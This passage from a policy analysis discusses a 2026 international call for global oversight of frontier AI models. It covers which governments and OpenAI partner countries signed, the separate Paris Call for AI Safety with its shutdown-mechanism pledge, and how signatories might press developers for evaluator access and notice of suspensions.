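The call is not binding, does not ask for a slowdown or a pause, and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The call therefore lacks the support of the two countries that train most frontier models and the host that knows most about testing them. In an interview with Politico, relayed in Enikos' *AI*, Stubb said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN's name.

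Half of the 14 known partners in OpenAI for Countries signed: Australia, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, a member of the education branch, also signed, as did Kenya and South Africa, where OpenAI's clinic programme is due to expand. These governments evidently don't think their partnerships have settled the question of control. They asked all developers for mandatory testing and access for evaluators. As far as published terms show, none of them had obtained either from OpenAI.

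A government can get things through a group that it could not get alone, and signing may have been easier than bargaining. Australia had a more immediate reason to join, since ministers had just learned of the Medicare breach and used it to argue for joining. Norway had less at stake with OpenAI than the January partner list implied, because Microsoft had already taken over at Narvik. The United Arab Emirates' signature is the hardest to reconcile with its conduct. The country endorsed independent evaluation with sufficient access, but outsiders cannot examine the version of ChatGPT that G42 and OpenAI were reportedly preparing for its officials.

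In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed a separate French appeal, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. Shutdown mechanisms are a sensible precaution against dangerous models, but they don't reassure a host government that fears losing access to a useful one. The host would also need to know who can order a shutdown, on what evidence and with how much notice, and Anthropic's customers knew none of this on the afternoon of 12 June.

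The seven OpenAI partners that signed in September could raise these points without waiting for a UN institution. As their agreements come up for renewal, they could add the call's wording on evaluators and a duty to give notice of any suspension. OpenAI could refuse one government fairly easily, but it would be more awkward to refuse seven that had publicly asked for the same thing, including an investor in its data centres.
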